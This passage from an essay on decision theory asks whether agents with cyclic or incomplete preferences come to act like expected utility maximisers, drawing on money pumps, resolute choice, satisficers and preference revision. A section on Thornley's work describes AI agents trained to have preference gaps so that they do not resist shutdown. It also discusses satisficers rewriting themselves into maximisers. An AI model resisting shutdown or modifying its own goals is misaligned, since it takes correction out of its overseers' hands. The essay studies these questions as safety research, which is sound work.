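He may be right about what is rational, but a program that carries out a stored plan will refuse the third offer unless its designers made it reconsider at every step. Following a plan may also be easier for it than changing its preferences. It would have to keep A despite preferring C, but it would save the $20. This weakens the prediction that inconsistent agents will change what they want. It weakens Armstrong's claim that they will come to behave like maximisers less, because an observer who saw the program refuse all three offers could take it for an agent that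 ranks A first.

### Whether the payment is a loss

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2021) defends the idea that such arguments give us reason to expect advanced AI to pursue goals consistently. She has also raised an objection to them. Paying a penny to go round her cycle would be bad for the pizza buyer if her preferences were consistent, but they aren't, and she considered every swap worth making. It is unclear why she should change her preferences because of the lost penny and ignore the improvements she paid it for.

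Grace's objection applies to more than pizza. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It has four apples. It sells two for $1 each and spends the $2 on one apple, which leaves it with three. If it does this again, it has two. It didn't mind any of these trades, so it seems to value two apples as much as four. If it also thinks a loaf of bread is worth $2, then the loaf is worth both one apple and two apples, so its value for bread is inconsistent too. Grace compares this to logic, where a contradiction implies everything. Such an agent can say that it would be better to become more consistent, but it can equally well say that it would be better to become less so. She notes that slightly inconsistent people don't seem to be indifferent between everything, and she has the impression that they become more consistent with time. She wanted an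 account of why, preferably one that would also work for alien minds.

The best reply is that an inconsistent agent need not combine its preferences in this way. The individual trades imply that two apples are as good as four only if the agent's preferences are transitive, and they are not. The agent can still prefer four apples to two when it compares them directly. Similarly, the academic prefers A to A less $20, and a chain of other preferences need not override that.

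Gustafsson makes this more precise with a rule for choosing from several options. The rule excludes an option Y if the agent prefers some available option X to Y and also prefers X to everything that she prefers Y to. Suppose the academic can choose between A, B, C and A less $20. The rule excludes only A less $20. She prefers A to it, and she also prefers A to B, the only option she prefers A less $20 to. She therefore has a reason not to end up with A less $20, even though she has no consistent ranking of the contracts.

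The objection is harder to sustain against the money pump for agents with foresight, because the academic pays $20 and is left with the contract she already had.

Another of Gustafsson's pumps, adapted here to the contracts, shows the loss more clearly. The academic is going to receive A, B or C at random, with equal chances. The dean says that after the draw, he will offer to exchange her contract for the one she prefers to it, at a price of $40. She knows that she would accept, which would leave her with the same one-in-three chance of each contract but $40 less. She therefore pays him $20 beforehand not to make the offer. She now has the lottery she started with, less $20, which is worse regardless of how the contracts compare.

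So the academic can recognise a loss without having consistent preferences, but it doesn't follow that she should make them consistent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is equally dissatisfied with avoiding money pumps and with a brute preference for consistency as reasons to do so. Such a meta-preference would give an agent a reason to change even if it never lost money, but the money-pump argument would not.

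Some agents that pay to go around a cycle may not have lost anything. A reply to the LessWrong post *a confusion about preference orderings* describes an agent that is happy to go from A to B to C forever, even if it has to pay for every round. It may value the whole sequence of events, and its preferences about sequences may contain no cycles. The academic, for example, could enjoy negotiating with deans so much that $60 a round seems reasonable to her. Gustafsson allows such redescriptions only when the added detail is something a rational person could care about, because otherwise anyone could explain away any cycle. That seems a sensible rule for deciding who is irrational, but an agent that enjoys going around the cycle has no reason to change, even if it counts as irrational under the rule.

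### An agent that needs a cycle

Armstrong later described a type of agent that would not turn itself into a maximiser. In his example from *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), three actions produce utilities of 0, 5 and 10. One action becomes unavailable at random, and the agent chooses between the other two. It wants its expected utility to be between 4 and 6. A designer might want such a limit because an agent that gets as much utility as possible could use extreme methods with dangerous side effects.

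Formally, the agent maximises f(E(U)), where E(U) is its expected utility and f is 1 between 4 and 6 and 0 everywhere else. A policy specifies a choice from each of the three pairs, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies. Each pair comes up with probability 1/3, so a policy's expected utility is the average of its three choices.

| Choice from 0 and 5 | Choice from 5 and 10 | Choice from 0 and 10 | Expected utility | Ranking that the choices fit |
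|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 | 0, 5, 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 | 0, 10, 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.33 | 5, 0, 10 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | none: cyclic |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | none: cyclic |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 | 10, 0, 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.67 | 5, 10, 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.33 | 10, 5, 0 |

Only the two cyclic policies are acceptable. Changing any single choice in either of them moves the expected utility by at least 5/3, which takes it out of the range.

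Even if the ranking allows ties, no utility function over the three actions can describe what this agent does. If the agent tossed a coin to choose from whichever pair came up, its expected utility would be (0 + 0 + 5 + 5 + 10 + 10)/6 = 5, which is acceptable. But an expected utility maximiser would be willing to choose at random only if it considered all eight policies equally good, and this agent finds six of them unacceptable.

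The agent violates independence because it considers a certain 0 and a certain 10 equally bad but likes an even chance of getting either, which has an expected utility of 5. Gustafsson has a money pump for agents that violate independence, but this agent wouldn't mind it. Suppose it will get 10 if a coin lands tails and 0 if it lands heads, and someone plans to offer it 5 in place of the 0 after heads. The agent would accept, because 5 is in its range and 0 isn't. Before the toss, however, the planned offer raises its expected utility to 7.5, which is too high, so it would give up 0.5 to prevent the offer. That leaves it with 4.5, when it could have had 5 by planning to refuse, but it considers 4.5 just as good as 5. As Gustafsson says about money, giving it away isn't irrational if you don't prefer to have more.

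With these numbers, the agent also has no need to modify itself. It can wait until it knows which action is missing, choose 5 if possible, and otherwise toss a coin between 0 and 10. Its expected utility is then 5 whichever pair it faces.

If the actions are worth 0, 4 and 11, waiting no longer works. The cyclic policies still have an expected utility of 5, and the nearest alternatives have 3.67 and 6.33, so once again only the cyclic ones are acceptable. But if the agent waits and finds that 11 is missing, neither remaining action nor a coin toss can give it more than 4. It fails whatever it does, so it no longer cares whether it gets 4 or 0. An agent that could modify itself in advance would want to prevent this. It could adopt a cyclic policy, which has an acceptable expected utility as long as the agent doesn't yet know which action will be missing. Tossing a coin over every pair would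 also work, but following a strict ranking of the three actions would not. If the agent couldn't modify itself in time, it might do better to avoid finding out which action was missing.

In this example, the ability to self-modify can lead an agent into a cycle. The example doesn't show that the academic would keep her preferences, because she prefers more money to less and the dean can offer her one trade after another. It also wouldn't give the designer much protection, because the agent can meet its target by tossing a coin between an extreme action and a useless one.

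### Agents that settle for enough

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a certain level. If a satisficer with a target of 4 faced the choice between 0, 5 and 10, it would accept five of the eight policies, including the one that always takes the larger number. More expected utility never makes an option unacceptable to a satisficer, so it can always act as a maximiser would if its target is within reach. The agent that wants to stay between 4 and 6 can't do this, because the maximiser's policy gives it 8.33.

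In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong argued that a satisficer that can improve itself can easily reach its target by becoming a maximiser. A commenter, BruceyB, gave an example in which it would have to become one. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips and is about to go on a game show. The host tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, he offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10. As a satisficer, she would accept the 9, so she can expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. As a maximiser, she would wait for the 10, so she could expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. She can therefore reach her target only by becoming a maximiser before the show.

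If her target were 8.5, she could stay as she was or become a maximiser, and the definition of a satisficer does not determine which. Armstrong reported in a 2015 post that satisficers could end up behaving very differently from one another, and that an agent that roughly maximises one utility function might become a strict maximiser of another. Even if an inconsistent agent becomes consistent, it may be hard to predict what it will then want.

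Another commenter pointed out that instead of rewriting herself, Sally could choose the best strategy for the whole show when she first walks on stage, and that this strategy would include turning down the 9 paperclips.

### Choosing a whole policy at once

In his 2015 post, Armstrong calls the general version of this an "ultra choice". The agent considers every possible policy, a policy being a complete set of instructions for what to do in each situation, and picks one by its expected consequences. It never makes another choice. A money pump needs a series of choices, so the dean has nothing to exploit.

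The academic's policies would leave her with A, B, C or A less $20. She can rule out the last, since she could have A for free, and then choose one of the others and follow the instructions for getting it. If she chose a plan but reconsidered at each offer, the dean could still get her money. Choosing a policy is in effect resolute choice for every situation she might ever face, and it has the same drawback. If her policy is to keep A, she will refuse C at the third offer even though she prefers it.

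Choosing a policy also doesn't settle which contract she should aim for. She prefers C to A, A to B and B to C, so whichever she picks, she would rather have another. Some philosophers see this as evidence of irrationality in itself, even without a sequence of trades. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, points out that their conclusion follows only if her preferences between pairs carry over to a choice from all three. She might prefer C to A when only those two are on offer, but be content with A when B is also available.

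An agent that violates independence has less trouble choosing a policy. The agent that wants an expected utility between 4 and 6 can compare all its policies without forming a cycle, because each is either acceptable or not. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that agents can give up independence without becoming exploitable, and that the agents most stable under reflection may be ones that violate it. The post draws on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before receiving any information. Such an agent has no reason to become an expected utility maximiser when it faces Armstrong's game with 0, 4 and 11.

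Real agents could not compare all their policies, because the number doubles with each additional choice between two options. Forty such choices give more than a trillion policies. Armstrong suggests that a limited agent might make an approximate ultra choice. Or it might record its decisions and, when the record became too long to consult, replace it with a utility function that fits those decisions. He expects agents with little memory to end up with different stable preferences from agents with little computing power or foresight.

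## Whether an agent with gaps in its preferences would fill them

Armstrong's prediction does not cover agents that cannot rank some of their options, because he assumes completeness. An agent with a preferential gap may have no cycle to remove. But no utility function describes it, so it will become an expected utility maximiser only if something makes it fill the gap.

### Telling a gap from a tie

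In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley describes someone who can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and who prefers neither. She might be indifferent, as she would be between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills. A small improvement to one option shows whether she is. If someone adds a dollar to one of the pots, she will want that pot. But if someone adds a dollar to the egg, she may still have no preference between it and the album, in which case she has a gap in her preferences.

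The collector prefers the egg with the dollar (A+) to the egg alone (A) but can't rank the album (B) against either. If both gaps were ties, her utility function would have to give all three the same number, which would contradict her preference for A+ over A.

A gap like this can arise when someone has no exact rate for trading off two things she cares about. Suppose the egg scores 10 for money and 0 for sentiment, and the album scores 0 for money and 10 for sentiment. The collector is sure only that money deserves between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight, and she prefers one option to another only if it scores higher at every weight in that range. At 60 per cent, the egg beats the album by 6 to 4, but at 40 per cent it loses by 4 to 6. Adding cash worth a tenth of the egg raises the egg's scores to 6.6 and 4.4. She still has no preference, because 4.4 is less than the album's 6. She prefers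 the egg with cash only once the cash is worth more than half as much as the egg.

### A money pump for gaps

Suppose the collector has the egg and the dollar, and a dealer has the album. He offers her the album for both, and since she doesn't consider this a change for the worse, she may accept. He then offers to trade the egg back for the album, and she may accept again. She has then gone from A+ to B to A and lost a dollar.

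If she accepts every swap that isn't a change for the worse, the order of the offers determines what she ends up with, even though her preferences stay the same. When the dealer offers the album and then the egg, she finishes with the egg. When he offers the egg first, she turns it down because she already has the egg and a dollar, and then she accepts the album.

The dealer can't rely on this scheme, because the collector is free to keep the album, and then the dealer has only made an exchange. Gustafsson calls such a money pump non-forcing. He thinks the collector should refuse the first swap, since it could leave her with A, which is worse than the A+ she has, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to A+.

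But he found that a dealer can exploit this caution too. In a version of his example with the egg and the album, the collector starts with the egg alone, and losing a dollar or two on either side doesn't close the gap. The dealer announces four offers, and the dealings end as soon as she accepts one:

1. She pays $1 and keeps the egg.
2. She pays $2 and keeps the egg.
3. She swaps the egg for the album.
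4. She swaps the egg for the album and pays $1.

She might accept or refuse the fourth offer. Refusing the third could therefore leave her with the album less $1, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the album, so she would accept the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and she might choose either. Refusing the first could therefore leave her with the egg less $2, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the egg less $1. So she accepts the first offer and pays $1, although she could have kept the egg for free by refusing all four offers.

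Like Gustafsson's pump for cyclic preferences, this one assumes decision-tree separability, which means the options the collector has already turned down can't affect what she chooses next.

### A committee with vetoes

The collector can also avoid the pump by keeping what she has unless she prefers the alternative. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) interpreted gaps this way and compared an agent with gaps to a committee in which any member can veto a change. In his example, one member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. They will trade a plain pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for one with both, but they will never trade pepperoni for mushrooms or the reverse. Wentworth argued that such a committee, in which every member has a utility function, can represent any preferences over a finite number of options as long as the preferences contain no cycles.

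The order of offers matters to the committee too. If it starts with a plain pizza and a waiter offers pepperoni and mushrooms one after the other, it ends up with whichever he offered first. This is path dependence, and Wentworth thought it was common. His main example was a financial market, where each trade changes how wealth is divided among the traders, and therefore how the market responds to later offers. He concluded that such a system has no utility function but doesn't waste anything.

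### A contract to fill the gap

The AI researcher Nate Soares later convinced Wentworth that he was wrong about the waste. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the members of a committee can all gain by agreeing in advance to act as if the gap were filled. They use themselves as the example:

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
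| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. Pepperoni is like A+, mushroom like A and anchovy like B. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Without these vetoes, some of their mushroom pizzas would be swapped for anchovy and some of their anchovy pizzas for pepperoni.

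For example, suppose that over 100 evenings they start with mushroom on 50 and with anchovy on 50, and receive at most one offer each evening. On 20 of the mushroom evenings someone offers them anchovy, and on 40 of the anchovy evenings someone offers them pepperoni. They could agree on any of the following:

| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's average utility | David's average utility |
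|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 30 | 30 | 40 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Only John gives up his veto | 30 | 70 | 0 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| John gives up his veto, and a coin toss decides whether David does | 30 | 50 | 20 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

If they both gave up their vetoes, David would gain nothing, because they would lose more anchovy than they received. With the coin toss, they can expect as much anchovy as before, and 20 evenings of mushroom become 20 evenings of pepperoni. They both gain 0.2.

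Wentworth and Lorell argue that a suitable lottery exists whenever an agent has a gap like the collector's. The agent adds a preference for B over A with one probability and a preference for A+ over B with another. Raising the first probability makes B more frequent, and raising the second makes it less frequent, so some pair of probabilities leaves B as frequent as before. The only effect is then that the agent sometimes gets A+ instead of A, which is an improvement by its original preferences. They conclude that an agent will keep filling such gaps until a utility function describes it.

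But keeping the contract may be difficult. If the coin lands so that David keeps his veto, John can expect only 1.3, less than he had without a contract, so he would like to withdraw. To keep the contract, he needs to be able to stick to a plan he no longer likes.

The members also have to be short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that this is odd, but think it could happen if a designer or evolution chose the agent's preferences beforehand. If the members looked ahead while trading, they might accept a topping just to exchange it later, and its value would change as the chances to exchange it ran out. They might also disagree about which offers were likely, and so be unable to agree on the odds. Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as intuitive and say someone else should make it rigorous.

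### What the theorems require

Thornley checked the mathematical theorems that writers on AI safety have often said settle this question, and found that none of them states the result those writers attribute to it. The supposed result is that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow a strategy that is worse, by its own standards, than another available to it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the four axioms to a utility function but doesn't involve losses. Dutch book arguments concern bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. Under this theorem, an agent's policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities if no other policy does at least as well in all circumstances and better in some. But the theorem assumes that the agent's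 preferences are complete and transitive.

A commenter objected that every theorem has assumptions and that a summary in plain English will leave some of them out. He also proved that an agent can't have cyclic preferences if no series of swaps can drain its money. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that it rules out only cycles. The commenter's agent puts a price on every swap, so it has no gaps in its preferences. By the end, they agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a mistake.

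Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness. An agent that can safely keep gaps in its preferences therefore has less reason to satisfy those axioms too, although his argument against cyclic preferences still applies to it.

### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley's reply to the money pumps against agents with preference gaps is that an agent can follow a rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once the collector has given up A+ for the album, she won't accept A, so she keeps the album and hasn't lost anything by her own ranking.

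The rule also protects her from the dealer's four offers. By the second offer, she has turned down the egg less $1, so she won't accept the egg less $2. By the fourth, she has turned down the album, so she won't accept the album less $1. If she refuses the first offer, she will end up with either the egg or the album, and neither is worse than the egg less $1, so she no longer has to pay as a precaution.

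This is a form of resolute choice, but it is less demanding for the collector than for the academic with cyclic preferences, who had to refuse contract C while preferring it. The collector has no preference between the egg and the album, so her past choice only settles a decision she would otherwise make arbitrarily.

Thornley proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down X to reach a choice between Y and Z. It wouldn't have done so if both were worse than X. Now suppose the rule excludes Y for being worse than X, but the agent prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X, so the agent wouldn't have turned down X.

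The agent does need to know which options are coming. If the collector takes the album, loses it in a fire, and is then unexpectedly offered the egg, the rule excludes the egg because she turned down A+. It also excludes going home with nothing. Thornley would say that any loss here comes from her ignorance, not her preferences, but she would still need another way to decide.

Another objection is that adopting this rule amounts to filling the gap, since refusing the egg looks just like preferring the album. But the two differ in what she would do on other occasions. If she had never turned down A+, she might still pick the egg over the album, and might also pick it over the album plus a dollar. Detecting this would take many fresh choices, because a single series of trades, even a roundabout one, could also come from someone with a complete ranking who planned from the start to finish with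 a particular item.

### Choosing among whole plans

Later in 2023, Sami Petersen developed a more general rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent discards any plan still open to it that it likes less than another open plan, and any that it rates equal to a discarded one. It may then follow any remaining plan that wasn't already worse than another when it made an earlier choice.

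In the dealer's original scheme, the collector has three plans, which lead to A+, B and A. She discards the plan that leads to A because A+ is better, and picks either of the others. If she picks the plan that leads to B, she still can't switch to the one that leads to A, because it was worse than A+ when she started.

Petersen proved that nobody can force an agent that follows his rule into a sure loss, and that the agent will never choose a sure loss or pass up a sure gain of its own accord. The proof covers decisions that involve chance as well as ones where everything is known. The agent's preferences can have gaps, but they can't form a loop in which each option is at least as good as the next and one of them is strictly better. The proof also assumes that preferences stay the same between choices, so it doesn't apply to an agent whose preferences drift.

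This changes the case for signing a contract. Suppose an agent has A and knows that someone will offer it B for A, and then A+ for B. An agent that always keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative will refuse B and never get A+. An agent that compares whole plans will see that keeping A is worse than getting A+, so it will plan to end up with A+ or B. Similarly, it would never give John and David 50 evenings of mushroom if another available policy would turn 20 of them into pepperoni. It can get the benefits of the contract without changing its preferences, so the waste Wentworth and Lorell identified comes from trading one step at a time, not from the gap itself.

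Someone might object that the agent is under more pressure than this when it faces chance. If it has A and can swap it for an even chance of A+ or B, the gamble can't leave it with anything worse and may leave it with something better. This seems to be a reason to always take the gamble, which would mean that gaps partly fill themselves. But suppose an agent always prefers an option that could turn out better and can't turn out worse. Write B+ for the album with an extra dollar, and A− and B− for the egg and the album with a dollar less, and suppose none of these changes closes the gap. The agent would then have the following preferences:

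- B over an even chance of B− or A+, because B is better than B− and not worse than A+.
- An even chance of B− or A+ over A, because A+ is better than A and B− is not worse.
- A over an even chance of A− or B+, because A is better than A− and not worse than B+.
- An even chance of A− or B+ over B, because B+ is better than B and A− is not worse.

These preferences form a cycle, so an agent that wants to avoid cycles can't adopt the principle behind them. The gambles in Wentworth and Lorell's contracts don't have this problem because they leave the chance of B unchanged.

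### Whether the rule fills the gaps anyway

An agent that refuses to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down may have fewer and fewer options it can choose freely. After enough choices, it might behave exactly as if it had a complete ranking. Petersen calls this trammelling.

He argues that it doesn't happen when the agent knows all its options in advance. The collector could get A+ or B at the start, and A was never acceptable. When she refuses A later, she is only carrying out the plan she picked. He compares her to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict it will eat the hay, but its choice was still arbitrary.

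One critic replied that this only moves the trammelling to the start. For someone who cares about what the agent does, it matters little that another plan would also have been acceptable, since the agent now acts like one with a complete ranking. Petersen answered that the agent might pick the other plan if it faced the same choice again, which an agent with a strict preference would never do. This shows that the agent still has a gap, but it wouldn't reassure someone affected by whichever plan the agent picked.

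Unexpected options are a harder case. Suppose the collector chooses the album over A+, and only then learns that she can swap it for A. If she follows an extended version of the rule that considers what she turned down earlier, she will always keep the album, even though she doesn't prefer it to the egg. Petersen accepts that this is trammelling, but he proved that it has limits. No trammelling occurs if the agent discovers new choices but no new outcomes. For cases where it does discover new outcomes, he divides all the possible outcomes into classes, so that the agent can rank any two in the same class but no two in different classes. The agent always remains free to choose the best outcome in any class.

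This is a fairly weak guarantee. Suppose an agent could end up with either an egg or an album, plus any whole-dollar amount from $0 to $999, and no amount of money would make it prefer one item to the other. Of these 2,000 possible outcomes, the theorem guarantees a free choice only between the egg with $999 and the album with $999. Which of the agent's other gaps remain depends on which options it has already turned down.

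The theorem also doesn't apply to the collector, because she would prefer the egg plus enough cash to the album. She can rank the egg plus cash against either the egg alone or the album, but she can't rank the egg alone against the album. Her outcomes therefore don't divide into separate classes. Most people's preference gaps are probably like hers.

### Agents trained to have gaps

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes giving artificial agents preference gaps that remain however much one option is improved. He wants to keep the agents from resisting shutdown. Such an agent would have preferences between possible "lives" of the same length, for example preferring to earn its user more money, but none between lives of different lengths. It would then have no reason to give anything up for a longer or shorter life.

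Thornley defines preference only by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Wentworth's committee instead keeps what it has when it lacks a preference, but Thornley points out that some choices have no obvious current option to keep. He argues that money pumps would give his agents no reason to fill their gaps, because resolute choice is clearly possible for them, whether or not it is rational.

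The gaps would rarely show in practice, since almost anything a real agent does leaves some chance of a short life and some chance of a long one. Thornley shows that, under further conditions, his agent would maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of life is. He notes that it would therefore have a complete ranking of the uncertain options it met in practice, despite the gaps in its preferences between certain outcomes.

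Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested whether training could produce such gaps. Their agents moved around small grids and collected coins. In one grid, each run lasted four steps, or eight if the agent pressed a button. The extra steps let it reach a more valuable coin, so an agent that only maximized the value of its coins would always press the button.

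To prevent this, the researchers reduced the reward for lengths that the agent had already chosen often. In run i of a series, a coin of value c earned

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is how many earlier runs had the same length, k is the number of possible lengths and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. Suppose λ is 0.9 and there are two possible lengths. If the agent's first two runs were both long, it would earn 0.9 times the basic reward for a third long run, but about 1.11 times for a short one. The agent couldn't tell which run it was in or remember earlier ones, so it couldn't simply alternate. The researchers proved that the best policy is to choose each length equally often at random and collect as much as possible in either case.

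The agents learned to do both fairly well, and they needed only slightly more training to collect coins effectively than agents with an ordinary reward. The longer run offered more coins, so their random choices didn't just reflect a tie. The experiments are therefore good evidence that training can produce a gap in behaviour, but much weaker evidence that a gap would last in a more capable agent. These agents learned only how often to take each action in each situation, and they couldn't sign a contract or rewrite their own preferences.

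## How the order of choices decides which consistent ranking results

Before making any decisions, the academic could settle on one of the three rankings that reverse just one of her cyclic preferences. Or she could keep all her preferences and give one up only when a decision forces her to. The order of the decisions would then determine what she ends up wanting.

### An agent that remembers its choices

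Armstrong (2014), in *Model of unlosing agents*, describes an agent of the second kind. It begins with flawed preferences and keeps track of three things:

- D, the decisions it has made so far.
- U, the utility functions that fit D, meaning that an agent maximising any one of them would have made the same decisions.
- P, its original preferences, which may contain cycles and gaps.

At the start D is empty, so U contains every utility function. When a new decision arrives, the agent takes these steps:

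1. It rules out any option that would leave U empty.
2. From the options that remain, it picks the one that conflicts least with P.
3. It adds the choice to D, drops the utility functions that no longer fit, and adjusts P to match.

The agent always has something left to choose. Any utility function still in U ranks some option highest, and choosing that option keeps the function in U.

Suppose the academic follows this rule, and three universities in turn each offer her a choice between two of the contracts. She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. For simplicity, we assume she never counts two contracts as tied.

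| Order of the offers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, B or C, C or A | A | B | A | A, B, C |
| B or C, C or A, A or B | B | C | B | B, C, A |
| C or A, A or B, B or C | C | A | C | C, A, B |

In the first row, choosing A over B leaves three of the six possible rankings, and choosing B over C leaves only one. She would like to choose C at the third university, but no utility function puts A above B, B above C and C above A, so she has to choose A. She starts with the same preferences in every row, and each time she acts against the one that comes up last.

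Even then her utility function is not completely settled, since B could lie anywhere between A and C. Later choices between gambles would narrow U further.

Armstrong therefore regards such an agent as equivalent to an expected utility maximiser whose utility function is not settled in advance. An observer can later find a utility function that explains all of the agent's decisions, but could not have predicted which one without knowing the order of the offers.

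Armstrong offered the model as a proof that unlosing agents can exist, not as a design. A real version would need limits on U. Otherwise the agent could keep paying to trade around a cycle and still fit an absurd utility function, such as one that values losing money to people called Rob on alternate Wednesdays.

One critic pointed out that the cycle remains. Depending on which university approached her first, she would have chosen A over B, B over C, or C over A. No single utility function describes her choices across these three situations. Armstrong replied that an agent can lose something only through decisions it actually faces. An agent that knows it will never encounter two particular outcomes has no reason to work out which it prefers.

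The commenter Wei Dai objected that an agent should aim to find the right utility function and maximise it. In his view, consistency should follow from that, and agreeing with one's past choices has no value in itself. Armstrong answered that nobody knows the right utility function yet, and that an agent can make decisions in the meantime without letting others exploit it. But he accepted that a strictly unlosing agent might lock in some early decisions. If the academic chose carelessly at the first two universities, she can never go back on the ranking those choices imply. Armstrong was more interested in a "mainly unlosing" agent, which could accept an occasional loss.

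### A loss that the rule allows

Another commenter found a situation in which the rule does not protect the agent. The academic will receive A, B or C at random. After the draw, she may pay $1 to switch from A to C, from C to B, or from B to A. She may then switch once more on the same terms. Each switch is worth more than $1 to her.

| Contract drawn | After the first switch | After the second switch | Ranking that fits her choices |
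|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | B | B, C, A |
| B | A | C | C, A, B |
| C | B | A | A, B, C |

She never completes a cycle, so the rule never requires her to refuse a switch. But after the switches she has the same one-in-three chance of each contract as before, and she is $2 poorer.

She would turn that deal down if anyone proposed it openly because, as Armstrong noted, all three of the rankings she might adopt favour a random contract for nothing over a random contract for $2. After the draw she doesn't feel cheated, because whichever contract she drew, she now holds the one at the top of the ranking she has adopted. She can see the loss only from her position before the draw, when her later choices have not yet given her a ranking.

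Armstrong used the example to argue for breaking cycles early. If the agent had settled on the ranking A, B, C beforehand, she would finish with A every time. She would pay nothing if she drew A, $1 if she drew B and $2 if she drew C, for an average of $1.

The critic who had objected to the remaining cycle replied that an agent that broke its cycles at the outset would be an ordinary expected utility maximiser. That seems right if it breaks all of them, but the appeal of Armstrong's agent was that nobody had to work out its utility function in advance. As a compromise, the agent could break a cycle only when it can see costly offers coming, but this doesn't help if the dean announces the switches after the draw. It also doesn't determine which ranking the academic should adopt. If she had settled on B, C, A or on C, A, B, she would also have got her favourite contract for an average of $1.

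### Changing as few preferences as possible

An agent with inconsistent preferences could try to choose a consistent ranking by looking at all her preferences together. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, which niplav (2023) later summarised, represents preferences as a graph. Each option is a dot, and an arrow runs from the preferred option to the other one. In a consistent ranking without ties, exactly one arrow joins each pair of dots and the arrows never form a loop. The best repair is the consistent ranking that takes the fewest changes to reach. Adding or removing an arrow counts as one change, so reversing one counts as two.

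The academic's graph is a loop of three arrows. She can reach the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B by reversing one arrow, which takes two changes. The other three rankings take four changes. The method therefore leaves her with the same three candidates as the unlosing rule, all tied.

Such ties are common. For up to five options, niplav generated every possible graph and counted the repairs that tied for best. For six and seven options, niplav used samples of graphs.

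| Number of options | Average number of equally good repairs | Graphs with a single best repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 28% |
| 4 | 4.9 | 16% |
| 5 | 9.4 | 10% |
| 6 | 18.1 | 6% |
| 7 | 36.4 | 4% |

These averages probably exaggerate the problem for real agents, because they weight every graph equally, including ones with hardly any arrows. A person who has compared none of her five options has 120 equally good repairs, even though she is only undecided and has no cycle to break.

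Finding the best repairs can also be slow. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Checking every ranking soon becomes impractical as the number of options grows, since 20 options can be ranked in about 2.4 quintillion ways.

### Deciding which preferences to keep

In 2022, Haret and Wallner, in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, studied an agent that has a consistent ranking and then has to accept a new preference that conflicts with it. Their example is a streaming service that believes a user prefers the arthouse film (a) to the biopic (b) and the biopic to the comedy (c). The user then tells the service that she prefers the comedy to the arthouse film. The service has to put c above a, and there are three ways to do it:

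| New ranking | Old comparisons it reverses |
|---|---|
| c, a, b | a over c, b over c |
| b, c, a | a over b, a over c |
| c, b, a | all three |

The last ranking differs from the old one more than it needs to. The other two are equally close to the old ranking, and they differ only in whether the service keeps "a over b" or "b over c".

Haret and Wallner proposed six conditions that any reasonable method of revising preferences should meet, adapted from the theory of how people should revise beliefs. The revised preferences must fit the new information. If the new information is compatible with the old preferences, the agent keeps both in full. The revised preferences must be consistent whenever the new information is, and wording must not affect them. The last two conditions require that learning two things together give the same result as learning one and then taking account of the other,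 as long as the second is compatible with the preferences that result from the first.

They proved that a method meets all six conditions exactly when it orders every possible ranking by closeness to the old preferences and then selects the closest ones that fit the new information. One such method measures closeness by counting reversed comparisons. The conditions therefore allow ties for closest, as in the film example.

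The service can't just record what the two best rankings have in common. They agree only that c is above a, which is also true of c, b, a, so this record would let back in a ranking that the method had rejected. Haret and Wallner proved that every measure of closeness with a few natural properties has the same problem.

To get a single ranking, the agent needs preferences about which of its preferences to keep. The procedure that Haret and Wallner describe in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences (Extended Abstract)* uses a priority list of the old comparisons between neighbouring options. Take an old ranking a, b, c, d and the new preference for c over a:

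1. The agent starts with c over a, and with the old comparisons that can't be part of a conflict, which here are a, b and c over d.
2. It takes the comparison at the top of the list, a over b, and adds it.
3. It tries to add b over c, finds that this would complete a cycle, and skips it.
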